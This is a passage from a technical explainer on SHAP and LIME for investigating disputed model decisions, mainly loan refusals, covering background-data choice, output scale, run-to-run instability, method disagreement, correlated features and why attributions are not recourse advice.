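The interventional version compares the applicant with background rows that the team supplies, one row at a time. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains why this is fast. A mixture of the applicant and a background row reaches a given leaf only if certain features come from the applicant and certain others from the background row, so the algorithm can calculate the leaf's contribution directly from the number of features of each kind. For example, if a mixture reaches a leaf with a risk of 0.40 only when debt comes from the applicant and recent applications from the background row, that leaf adds 0.20 to the value for debt and subtracts 0.20 from the value for applications. Adding up the contributions from all the leaves and averaging over the background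 rows gives the SHAP values.

The path-dependent version is awkward to use in a dispute because its values depend on how training arranged the tree. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees that make identical predictions, yet the same feature has a positive path-dependent value in one and a negative value in the other. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out that the interventional version depends only on the model's inputs and outputs. The interventional version also lets the team choose the comparison, which is a good reason to prefer it for answering a complaint.

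An analyst can choose a version of SHAP without meaning to. According to the SHAP documentation, the default setting uses the interventional version if the analyst passes background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Two analysts could therefore explain the same refusal with the same package and get different values because one left out the optional background data. For the interventional version, the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen background rows.

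### Changing the comparison

Comparing a refused applicant with random rows from all past applicants is convenient, but it can hide reasons for the refusal. Merrick and Taly explained one refusal by a model trained on data from the loan company Lending Club, comparing the borrower first with all applicants and then with only the accepted ones. The model gave the borrower a risk score of 0.28.

| | Against all applicants | Against accepted applicants |
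|---|---|---|
| Average score of the comparison group | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts rank first in both lists. But a lender that based its letter on the first column would tell the borrower that his debt, credit score and income played no part, although all three helped separate him from the people who got loans.

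The choice of comparison group can also change which factor contributes most. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit decisions and compared each declined applicant with people who had narrowly passed. One declined applicant had a serious recent delinquency (a long-overdue debt) and was using 53 per cent of his available credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, his delinquency contributed 1.87 to a log-odds gap of 1.76, and his credit use contributed −0.07. They then compared him with people who had narrowly passed and whose records the model treated as more like his. All of them had missed payments, but on average they used only 27 per cent of their credit. The contribution of delinquency fell to 0.61, and that of credit use rose to 1.14.

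They picked that case because the change was unusually large. Switching the comparison group in this way changed the leading factor for 32 per cent of all the simulated applicants who were refused. Keeping the comparison group fixed and replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it for 7 per cent. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the leading factor more than the model's errors did.

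The law does not always settle which group an applicant should be compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov note that Regulation B, the US rule on giving reasons for credit refusals, and its official interpretations describe comparisons both with all applicants and with those who scored at or slightly above the passing score.

Choosing a narrow comparison group also removes some features from the explanation. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explains a model's estimate of a 74-year-old man's risk of death. When the comparison group was the general population, his age and sex dominated the explanation. When it was other older men, sex dropped out, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. A doctor would probably find the second explanation more useful, but it would be a poor choice for an auditor investigating whether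 the model treats men and women differently.

Averaging over a varied background can also hide a feature's influence. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour. The average attribution to time of day was 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet time of day had the largest attribution in more than 60 per cent of the comparisons with a single background row. Its attributions were strongly positive against some hours and strongly negative against others, so they nearly cancelled out. An investigator can catch this by checking the spread of the single-row values before relying on their mean.

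### Probability, log-odds or the decision itself

Many classifiers compute log-odds first and convert them to a probability. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For a binary classifier built with XGBoost, a gradient-boosting package, TreeSHAP explains the log-odds by default. The SHAP values for the woman the bank refused at a risk of 0.31 would then add up, together with the background average, to −0.80. The bank's limit of 0.20 is −1.39 on the same scale. Someone who expects probabilities could mistake the negative total for low risk.

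The analyst can convert the total back to a probability but can't convert each value separately, because the effect of a given change in log-odds on the probability depends on the starting point. A rise of 1 in log-odds takes a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but takes 0.05 only to about 0.13. To get values in probability units, the analyst has to set the software to explain the probability. For tree models, the `shap` package currently allows this only with the interventional version.

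The sign of a SHAP value can depend on whether the model's output is measured in log-odds or probability. Sudjianto and Burakov show that averaging log-odds differs from averaging probabilities. In a variant of their example, a model has one feature, and two background applicants have estimated risks of 0.50 and 0.018. Their log-odds are 0 and −4, which average −2, while their risks average 0.26. Another applicant has a risk of 0.18, or −1.5 in log-odds. The feature's SHAP value is the difference between this applicant's output and the background average, which is +0.5 in log-odds but −0.08 in probability.

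In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) analyse simple models with two independent features. They find that Shapley explanations of a model's log-odds, probability and accept-or-reject decision can disagree about the sign of a feature's contribution and about which feature matters most.

Most complaints concern the decision, and its SHAP values can differ greatly from those for the estimated risk. If the lender in the earlier example, which refuses anyone above 0.50, uses a single applicant as its background data, each figure in the table of coalitions is one model output. Only two coalitions lead to a refusal: payment history with savings, and all three features together. If refusal counts as 1 and approval as 0, payment history and savings get 0.5 each. Loan size gets zero because adding it never changes an approval to a refusal, even though it raised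 the estimated risk by 0.10.

Kumar and Chandran show that SHAP values for the decision jump at the limit, so two almost identical applicants on either side of it can receive very different explanations. For incident work, it seems sensible to explain the score by default and add the decision when someone disputes the refusal itself. The team should choose which output to explain before it sees the values, or it may end up choosing the explanation it likes best.

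### When the features are words

The same arithmetic works for text. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* treats a language model as a classifier whose classes are tokens. The prompt's tokens are the features, and the investigator picks one output token to explain. For the travel assistant, *v*(*C*) could be the log probability of "Portland" when only the words in *C* are present. The question "Where is the Space Needle?" has five words, which form 32 coalitions, few enough to run the model on every one.

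Text has no obvious equivalent of a background row. If the investigator deletes absent words, the baseline is an empty question, and many coalitions are fragments such as "is Needle?", which users rarely type. The investigator can instead substitute other words. Replacing one landmark with another keeps the sentence natural, but the values then explain why the assistant said "Portland" more readily for this landmark than for others. Mindful Modeler makes the same point about swapping place names.

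Because the customer's complaint compares Portland with Seattle, the investigator can use the log probability of "Portland" minus the log probability of "Seattle" as the value function. By linearity, each word's SHAP value is then its value for "Portland" minus its value for "Seattle". A word that raises both log probabilities by the same amount gets zero, so the investigator can focus on the words that favoured the wrong city.

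All this requires output probabilities. A team that runs an open model itself can read them directly. A commercial API may return none, as Mindful Modeler reports for GPT-5 and Claude, or only those of the few most likely tokens, which may not include "Seattle". The team can still score each altered prompt 1 if it produces "Portland" and 0 if it doesn't. But then a word that cuts the probability of "Portland" from 0.9 to 0.6 appears to have no effect if "Portland" remains the most likely token.

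Longer answers take more computation because the investigator explains each output token separately. After explaining one token, the investigator adds it to the prompt, keeps it fixed, and explains the next. With 8 input tokens and 6 output tokens, this produces 48 Shapley values. Mindful Modeler estimates that computing the values for even a single output token takes at least a couple of hundred model calls.

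Grouping words into larger features reduces both the computation and the odd fragments. The investigator can treat "Space Needle", or a whole paragraph, as one feature. In a deployed assistant, the prompt usually contains much more than the customer's question, so a useful first pass might have three features: the company's standing instructions, the question and the page that the search component retrieved. That takes eight versions of the prompt. If the retrieved page gets most of the credit for "Portland" over "Seattle", the team should read the page before scoring individual words.

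## Would the same decision get the same explanation twice?

Not always. Four things can change the explanation of a refused loan:

- The explanation software draws new random samples.
- The applicant's details change slightly, for example when someone corrects her income by 2 per cent.
- The bank retrains its model.
- The analyst switches to a different explanation method.

Rerunning an explanation with new random samples doesn't change the decision, so any difference in the result is noise. Correcting an applicant's income or retraining the model can change how the model reaches its output, and then the explanation should change too. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Anyone with two conflicting explanations of one refusal needs to find out whether the samples, the input, the model or the method differed.

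### Running SHAP again on the same refusal

Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP values vary when the model and the input stay fixed. Their opening example comes from German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants. A neural network gave one applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. Two runs of KernelSHAP on this prediction had none of their top three features in common. One ranked her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, and the other ranked her savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

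Her case was unusually bad. In the main experiment, the researchers trained five types of model on each of four datasets and ran SHAP five times on every test case. Each run used a new random set of 100 background rows, a size that SHAP's tutorials often use. For each test case, they compared the explanations from all ten pairs of runs.

One of the datasets, Give Me Some Credit, describes borrowers by ten features and records who became seriously delinquent within two years. For an FT-Transformer, a transformer designed for tables, the leading feature differed in 42.9 per cent of the pairs of runs across 9,000 test borrowers. For 67.7 per cent of the borrowers, the leading feature was not the same in all five runs. It differed much less often for the same type of model on German Credit and on a small diabetes dataset, in 4.4 and 5.9 per cent of pairs respectively.

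The background rows probably caused most of the disagreement on Give Me Some Credit, because KernelSHAP's budget was large enough to cover all 1,024 coalitions of the dataset's ten features. On the same dataset, explanations of confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) sometimes varied more than explanations of predictions near 0.5.

### How the leading feature can change when the values barely move

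The same experiment looks reassuring when measured instead by ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes in the SHAP values. Hwang and colleagues found that the share of explanation pairs whose distance exceeded a baseline for randomly generated explanations rounded to 0 per cent.

Both results can be true because many features have nearly equal SHAP values. Suppose a borrower's late payments have a true value of 0.050 and her credit use has 0.048, and sampling makes the gap between them vary with a standard deviation of 0.004. If the gap is normally distributed, credit use ranks higher in 31 per cent of runs. Two runs disagree about which feature ranks higher 43 per cent of the time, even though the values move by only a few thousandths.

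The ℓ2 baseline is also easy to stay under, so staying under it is weak evidence of stability. The researchers distribute a total attribution of 0.4 randomly among the features and calculate the typical distance between two such explanations. With their settings for ten features, the threshold is about 0.125. If two features swap SHAP values, the distance reaches that threshold only if the values differ by about 0.09. Only 6.7 per cent of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit became delinquent, so most predicted risks are presumably low and most SHAP values small.

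The baseline for the top three features has the opposite problem, because any change in which features make the list exceeds it. Hwang and colleagues report that 49 per cent of pairs exceeded this baseline for the FT-Transformer, which means that the top three changed in those pairs. Knowing how often the top three change is more useful to a bank than either baseline.

Whether a swap between two nearly equal features matters depends on how the team uses the explanation. An engineer can investigate both features. But if a letter must name the main reason for a refusal, the reason some applicants receive would depend on the random draw.

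### A background that gives repeatable but different answers

Summarising the background data makes SHAP much more repeatable. K-means clustering sorts the training rows into groups and represents each by one typical row, which KernelSHAP weights by the group's size. Hwang and colleagues got very similar SHAP values across runs when they used 100 such rows.

A further comparison used reference values computed with the full training data as background. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features with a K-means background differed from the reference's top three in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons, depending on the type of model. The decision tree gives the cleanest result, because some neural-network runs didn't reproduce exactly the model output of the reference runs. For the tree, the top three differed in 89 per cent of comparisons with K-means and 6 per cent with random rows.

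Summarizing the background rows with K-means can hide the same effect in every run, because SHAP averages the model's *outputs* over the background rows, whereas K-means first averages the *inputs* within each group. For example, a group might contain ten borrowers, nine with no late payments and one with five, and the model might add 0.50 to the risk of anyone with more than two. The model adds an average of 0.05 across the group. But the group's average is half a late payment, which the software rounds to a value that occurs in the data, such as 0 or 1. The model adds nothing for the resulting row, so the effect disappears.

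K-means therefore reduces the noise but also changes the comparison. A bank could compare an applicant with 100 typical borrowers, but it should not present the result as a comparison with all its borrowers.

### Repeated runs of LIME

LIME draws new altered copies of the input each time it runs, and *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies this sampling as the major source of LIME's instability. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several inputs and counted how often each feature reached the top three. A decision tree divided the synthetic part of their data into six regions, and in each region three of the eight features determined the label.

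Different runs of LIME on the same input could select different features. In some regions, LIME also tended to choose the features that the tree used to split the data over those that mattered within the region. Drawing more perturbed copies of the input would only make LIME repeat that choice more consistently. Drawing the copies closer to the input recovered the right features in the one region where the researchers tried it.

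LIME was stable on other inputs. For one newsgroup post about cryptography, it selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. It also chose nearly the same five features over 50 runs when explaining a random forest that imitated COMPAS, a commercial tool for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending. A team can't know whether LIME is stable on its own case without running it more than once.

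LIME's explanations vary partly because of how it chooses which features to show. *S-LIME* (2021), which also ran LIME 100 times on a single case, points out that the Lasso step increases the chance of selecting spurious features. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes two measures of what changes between runs. According to *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), the Variables Stability Index measures whether LIME selects the same features each time, and the Coefficients Stability Index measures whether it gives them similar weights. The distinction is useful in a dispute because a reason that appears in only some runs is a bigger problem than a weight that varies a little.

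Researchers have tried several ways to make LIME steadier:

- *S-LIME* keeps adding altered copies until a statistical test indicates that the selection is stable. This avoids guessing the number in advance, but some cases may need many copies. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that querying the model takes up most of LIME's running time, so extra copies can be impractical for a slow model.
- *BayLIME* adds prior knowledge to the surrogate. This steadies the weights, but some of the steadiness then comes from the prior and not from the model being explained.
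- A method called DLIME replaces random copies with a cluster of real training rows, so it gives the same answer each time. *OptiLIME* warns that this kind of approach may approximate the model badly where there are few training rows.

In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene changed the distribution from which LIME draws altered copies of an input. Some distributions gave more consistent explanations than others on network-security data. But as with K-means, changing the distribution also changes what the weights measure.

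### A slightly different input

Suppose the bank discovers that it recorded the applicant's income 3 per cent too low. The corrected risk is still above the limit, so the refusal stands, but the explanation may change. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a score for this kind of sensitivity, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES). They make 20 copies of a case, add random noise of about 3 per cent to its numerical columns, and explain every copy. The score is

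$$\text{CIES}(x)=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right)$$

where $\phi_j(x)$ is the attribution of feature *j* in the original case and $x'_k$ is the *k*-th noisy copy. The weight $w_j$ is proportional to one divided by the feature's original rank, so changes in the leading features count most. A score of 0.85 means that the attributions moved, on average, by 15 per cent of their original weighted size.

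Văduva and colleagues used exact TreeSHAP on tree models, so random sampling in the explainer can't account for the changes. On a telecoms company's customer data, random forests scored 0.95 and XGBoost models scored 0.85. On employee data, LightGBM, another gradient-boosting package, scored about 0.94. Its average score fell to about 0.70 when the researchers trained it on data balanced with SMOTE, a technique that adds synthetic examples of the rarer outcome, and some individual employees had a score of 0.

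An explanation should change when the prediction does, because SHAP values have to add up to the new gap. A 3 per cent change can push a value across a threshold in one of the trees and shift the output. The researchers checked this by correlating CIES with the stability of the predictions. The correlation was 0.72 for random forests but only 0.33 to 0.44 for the three gradient-boosting packages. In many cases the explanation changed when the prediction hardly did, which can happen when one feature's SHAP value rises and another's falls by a similar amount.

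CIES has two weaknesses as a warning system. It measures the size of changes, so two nearly equal features can swap ranks while the score stays close to 1. The algorithm also adds noise after rescaling the columns. If rescaling sets the average income to zero, as it commonly does, an applicant with a nearly average income gets almost no noise, so the 3 per cent does not correspond to a 3 per cent error in her recorded income.

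LIME scored lower than SHAP on CIES for every model trained on the original, unbalanced data. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse on 32 datasets. It measured how much each explanation changed, on average, across 20 small changes to the input. For models with F1 scores (a measure of classification quality) between 0.90 and 0.95, the average change was 0.18 for LIME and 1.36 for KernelSHAP on cases that all the models classified correctly.

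Much of the conflict probably comes from the studies using different versions of SHAP. Pereira and colleagues used KernelSHAP with only 200 samples per explanation, on datasets that averaged more than 90 features, so their measure of sensitivity to the input probably includes a lot of sampling noise, which exact TreeSHAP doesn't have. Neither study shows that LIME or SHAP is steadier in general.

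In the larger benchmark, LIME was stable but had poor faithfulness. Pereira and colleagues measured faithfulness on a scale from −1 to 1 by testing whether altering features with higher scores had larger effects. For correctly classified cases, LIME's group averages ran from −0.08 to 0.28 and KernelSHAP's from 0.28 to 0.57. LIME's narrow kernel width of 0.1 may have contributed to its low averages. Stability alone is not enough reason to choose a method, because one that gave every applicant the same scores would be perfectly stable.

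### A retrained model

A bank that retrains its credit model may get almost the same predictions but different explanations. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes one way this can happen when features are correlated.

Suppose applicants with high debt also tend to have made many recent credit applications. Either feature would work almost equally well in the first tree, but a tiny difference in the training sample leads it to split on debt. That tree removes part of the error that either feature could have explained. According to the researchers, the remaining error slightly favours further splits on debt, so debt gains more of the splits and more of the SHAP credit as training continues. With another random seed, recent applications might have received more of the credit instead.

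Caraker and colleagues tested this on simulated data with five equally important, highly correlated features. As they added trees to a single model, the leading feature's share of the group's importance kept growing. The share stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the SHAP values. The stability score was 0.938 for a single model with about 15,000 trees, 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model, and about 0.978 for the averaged models. On a breast cancer dataset with many overlapping measurements, their own averaging method raised the score from 0.376 to 0.925. Simply retraining with different seeds and averaging scored about 0.86.

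These scores describe rankings of features across a whole dataset, so they don't show how often one person's explanation would change. Hwang and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that retraining generally changed explanations more than redrawing the background did on their two small datasets, and less on their two large ones.

Averaging over retrained models is a poor way to explain a past refusal. If the deployed model relies mainly on debt, an accurate explanation attributes the refusal mainly to debt, even if training with another seed would have produced a model that relied on recent applications. The averaged values describe a group of models, most of which never assessed the applicant. The averages are more useful for checking whether the data gives any reason to prefer debt to recent applications. To explain the refusal, the bank needs a saved copy of the model that made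 it.

### LIME and SHAP on the same decision

LIME and SHAP can disagree even with no sampling noise and a perfectly fitting surrogate. Suppose a model starts from a base risk, adds 0.20 for renting a home and adds 0.10 for a recent late payment. In the background data, 90 per cent of applicants rent and 5 per cent have a recent late payment, and the two are independent. An applicant who rents and has paid late gets these scores:

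| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Renting | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Recent late payment | 0.10 | 0.095 |

LIME's linear surrogate recovers the amounts that the model adds, though they shrink slightly if the software penalises large coefficients. SHAP multiplies each amount by how far the applicant differs from the background average, which reduces the contribution of renting because most applicants rent. If the applicant asks why her risk is higher than other people's, the late payment is the better answer. For an auditor who wants to know what the model penalises most heavily, the answer is renting.

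Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees looked for differences in the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw values from different methods were not directly comparable.

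The researchers used these complaints to define measures of agreement. *Feature agreement* is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* counts only the shared features that are in the same position. If the top three features are debt, income and postcode in one explanation and debt, postcode and applications in the other, feature agreement is two-thirds and rank agreement is one-third.

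One study applied six explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, to models of tables, text and images. The methods disagreed more on text than on tables. For a neural network that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For a network trained on the seven features of a COMPAS dataset, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.

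LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Both scored the same patches of each picture, so they were probably measuring much more similar things than they do on tables. The other four methods, which use the model's gradients to score single pixels, disagreed badly. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, for example, had a rank correlation of only 0.001. On tables, disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression, which the researchers suggest may be because complex models are harder to approximate.

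In a separate online study, practitioners saw conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of responses, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more about it. That can't help with a decision an existing model has already made, and two methods can agree on an unfaithful explanation.

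### What each remedy removes

The common remedies mostly deal with random sampling:

| Remedy | New random samples | Slightly different input | Retrained model | Different method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More samples | Reduces the change | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Repeated runs with reported spread | Reveals the change; averaging reduces it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Exact TreeSHAP with fixed background rows | Removes the change | No effect | No effect | No effect |
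| Averaging over retrained models | Some reduction | Not a direct remedy | Reduces the change, but explains a group of models | No effect |

More samples help slowly, because sampling error usually falls with the square root of the number of samples. In the example of late payments and credit use, reducing disagreement between runs from 43 to 5 per cent would take about 15 times as many samples. When Hwang and colleagues increased the background from 100 to 1,600 rows for the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three features fell from 49 to 19 per cent.

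A team may also have to sample more coalitions. German Credit has 16 features in this experiment, which form 65,536 coalitions, and KernelSHAP sampled at most 1,024 of them. Even when the researchers used every training row as background, the top three features changed in about 9 to 13 per cent of pairs for the neural networks. More samples don't make different methods agree. Krishna and colleagues ran the methods until the explanations settled, or with far more samples than earlier work recommended, and still found disagreement.

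Fixing the random seed may make the software produce the same explanation every time, but that explanation still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed, and another seed could have put a different feature first. The explanation may not even be repeatable, since Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's seed setting did not control the sampling of coalitions.

Exact TreeSHAP is the best remedy for the bank's tree ensemble. It samples no coalitions, so the only random choice in the interventional version is which background rows to use. The bank can use all the rows in its chosen comparison group, or draw a large sample once and save it. A small saved sample has the same problem as a fixed seed. Hwang and colleagues used KernelSHAP and a similar sampling method even for tree models, so their figures overstate the noise a team using TreeSHAP would face. TreeSHAP can't explain the FT-Transformer,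 however, because it is not a tree model.

Repeated runs work with any model. If KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition, averaging five runs with 100 different background rows each gives the same values as one run with all 500, because of linearity. The number of model calls is about the same, and the team also learns how much the values vary. Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours on one graphics card to explain 9,000 borrowers once, or roughly ten seconds each. At that rate, five runs for a single disputed case would take less than a minute.

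Their report on the German Credit applicant gives an idea of what a team might record:

| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range | Ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
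| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

None of these features ranked in the top three in four or more runs, whereas the median applicant in the dataset had three features that did. Near-ties can't fully explain her case, because the value for existing credits was 0.004 in some runs and 0.084 in another. A lender with this table should not tell her that existing credits were a main reason for the refusal, although a single run could have led it to do so. It should rerun SHAP with more background rows and coalitions before giving her any ranked list of reasons.

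## When is a stable attribution still misleading?

With exact TreeSHAP and a saved background dataset, the bank can reproduce the SHAP values for its refused applicant, but those values can still mislead readers. Correlated features are a common cause. Readers also misinterpret SHAP values when they treat them as advice or as facts about the world outside the model.

### Two copies of one column

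Suppose a table lists the same debt in dollars as $x_1$ and in euros as $x_2$, with both columns rescaled to a mean of 0. The model uses only the dollar column, so $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. For an applicant with a 1 in both columns, the prediction is 1 above the average, and SHAP divides that difference between the two columns.

How SHAP divides credit among features depends on the value function. KernelSHAP and interventional TreeSHAP fill in absent features independently of the known ones, whereas the conditional expectation averages only over people who share the known values.

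| Known features | Independent filling | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Dollars | 1 | 1 |
| Euros | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP values (dollars, euros)** | **(1, 0)** | **(½, ½)** |

The two columns of figures differ only where the euro debt is known and the dollar debt is not. Independent filling draws dollar debts from the whole background, where they average 0. Under the conditional expectation, everyone with a euro debt of 1 also has a dollar debt of 1, so the expected output is already 1. The feature added first therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over both orders gives each feature half.

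Real tables rarely contain exact copies of a feature, but they do contain near copies. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, describes a pattern typical of many credit-risk datasets, in which most features are weakly correlated (the median absolute correlation is about 0.20) and a smaller number are strongly correlated. The choice of value function matters most for the strongly correlated features.

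Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a version of the two-copies example to argue for independent filling. They separate an applicant's real attributes from the numbers that the software passes to the model. In the world, her dollar debt and euro debt always move together, but an engineer can change one number in the software and leave the other alone. To learn what an input does to the output, the engineer should set it by hand and let the others vary as they normally do. In the notation of causal inference, the result is

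$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_C=x_C)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_C,X_{\bar C})\bigr]$$

where *do* means that someone sets the value and doesn't merely observe it. The right-hand side is the average under independent filling. Lundberg and Lee had treated independent filling as a convenient approximation to the conditional expectation. Janzing and colleagues think they had this backwards, and that attempts to approximate the conditional expectation better would make SHAP worse.

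In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) see serious problems with both interventional and conditional Shapley values. Conditional values can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, which can be useful because it may show that another feature acts as a proxy for it. But they also depend on which columns the analyst lists. Suppose a model's expected output is 1 when both income and postcode are known and 0 otherwise, so each gets half the credit. If the analyst adds a district code that duplicates the postcode, then by their formulas income rises to two-thirds, while postcode and district code get a sixth each, although no prediction has changed. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different figures because one of them listed a redundant column.

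In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that both value functions are legitimate and that the choice depends on the application. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in ranked order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from independent filling. This result was almost certain, because in a linear model a feature's SHAP value under independent filling is exactly the amount by which the output changes when the feature is replaced with its average.

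In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the conditional expectation worked better. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep a few genes from each correlated group and drop the others. Conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to genes the model had dropped, which a biologist choosing genes for further tests would want. Independent filling did about as well with a model that shares weight among correlated genes. That model took seconds to tune and fit, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

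When a team investigates an incident, the choice between independent filling and conditional values depends on the complaint. If a supplier has corrupted the euro column, the team needs independent filling, which correctly gives that column zero credit. If a regulator asks whether the model's output carries information about a characteristic the bank left out, conditional values can help. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with a mortality model trained without body mass index on data about 25,535 people. Independent filling gave body mass index no credit, while conditional values gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses. They add that a plain correlation analysis can also find such proxies. Most disputes over a refusal concern what the bank's own model did, so independent filling is the better default.

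Path-dependent TreeSHAP also estimates conditional expectations, but it won't detect this kind of proxy because the trees contain no information about a column the model never received, as Kumar and colleagues point out.

Sometimes a team can avoid the choice by scoring correlated columns together. The two debts get a score of 1 under either value function when they are treated as one feature. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers some theoretical support for this approach. It proves that one group of correlated features is enough to make standard attributions fail on very simple functions, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed. However, a group's score doesn't show which column is responsible.

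### Inputs that could not exist

Independent filling has its own drawback, because it runs the model on people who could not exist. Suppose the bank's table contains debt, income and the ratio of debt to income. An applicant owes 20,000 and earns 40,000, so her ratio is 0.5. When SHAP treats the ratio as absent, it may take 0.1 from a background row and run the model on someone who owes 20,000, earns 40,000 and has a ratio of 0.1. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example with a column that is the product of two others.

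The model never met such a person in training, so nothing held its output there to a sensible value. A variant of the two-debts model shows how much this can matter:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+5(x_1-x_2)$$

The two debts are equal for every real applicant, so the bracket is zero and the model's predictions don't change. But under independent filling, the SHAP values for the applicant with a 1 in both columns are now 6 and −5. These values are exact, stay the same on every run, and describe the formula correctly. They would still lead an analyst to look for two large opposing influences on a decision that, for any real applicant, depends only on the size of the debt.

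LIME's default settings for tabular data can also produce people with impossible combinations of features. SHAP's conditional expectation avoids this in principle, but it requires estimating how the absent features are distributed for every coalition of present features, and any error in those estimates becomes an error in the explanation.

When one column is computed from others, a simpler repair is to explain the model's output in terms of the raw columns. The software fills in debt and income, then calculates the ratio from them before running the model, which removes the impossible ratios. Implausible combinations can still occur, such as a 22-year-old with a senior surgeon's income, so the team should check a sample of the mixed rows before trusting values for strongly correlated features.

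### Why a positive score is not advice

An applicant who gets a list of SHAP values will probably read it as a list of things to change. Changes that would reverse a decision are usually called recourse, and a SHAP value can suggest changing a feature in the wrong direction for recourse, even when the model has only one feature.

Suppose a credit score is $f(x)=x(4-x)$, where *x* is the number of open accounts, and SHAP compares everyone with a person who has no accounts. Someone with three accounts scores 3 and the reference person scores 0, so the SHAP value is +3. If she takes this to mean that more accounts help and opens a fourth, her score falls to 0. Closing one instead would have raised her score to 4, the highest possible.

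The attribution was correct about the difference between zero accounts and three, but she needed to know what happens near three, where the slope is −2. Kumar and colleagues give an example of an applicant who has a SHAP value of +2 but is already at the top of the curve, so a change in either direction would lower the score.

In Chen and colleagues' loan experiment, changing the features with the highest SHAP values did reduce the predicted risk. But their model was linear in log-odds, and they moved each feature to its average. In a linear model, moving a feature towards its average always removes some of its contribution. This isn't guaranteed in the bank's tree ensemble, and applicants can't change some features, such as age.

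A SHAP value can also credit a feature that didn't affect the decision. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some models and inputs, exact Shapley values are nonzero for features that are irrelevant to the prediction and zero for features that are relevant. The first can happen with a lender that refuses anyone with high debt or an unstable job. In the background data, half the people have high debt and half have an unstable job, and the two are independent. An applicant with high debt and a stable job is refused, and her debt alone guaranteed the refusal. With refusal counted as 1, the background average is 0.75, and SHAP divides the remaining 0.25 into +0.375 for her debt and −0.125 for her job.

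The negative value is defensible as a comparison with the background data, where a stable job reduces the chance of refusal. But if the lender tells her that her stable job counted in her favour, it misleads her, because no job could have helped her under the rule that applied to her.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP cannot be counted on to work better on real models than it does in these small, tidy examples.

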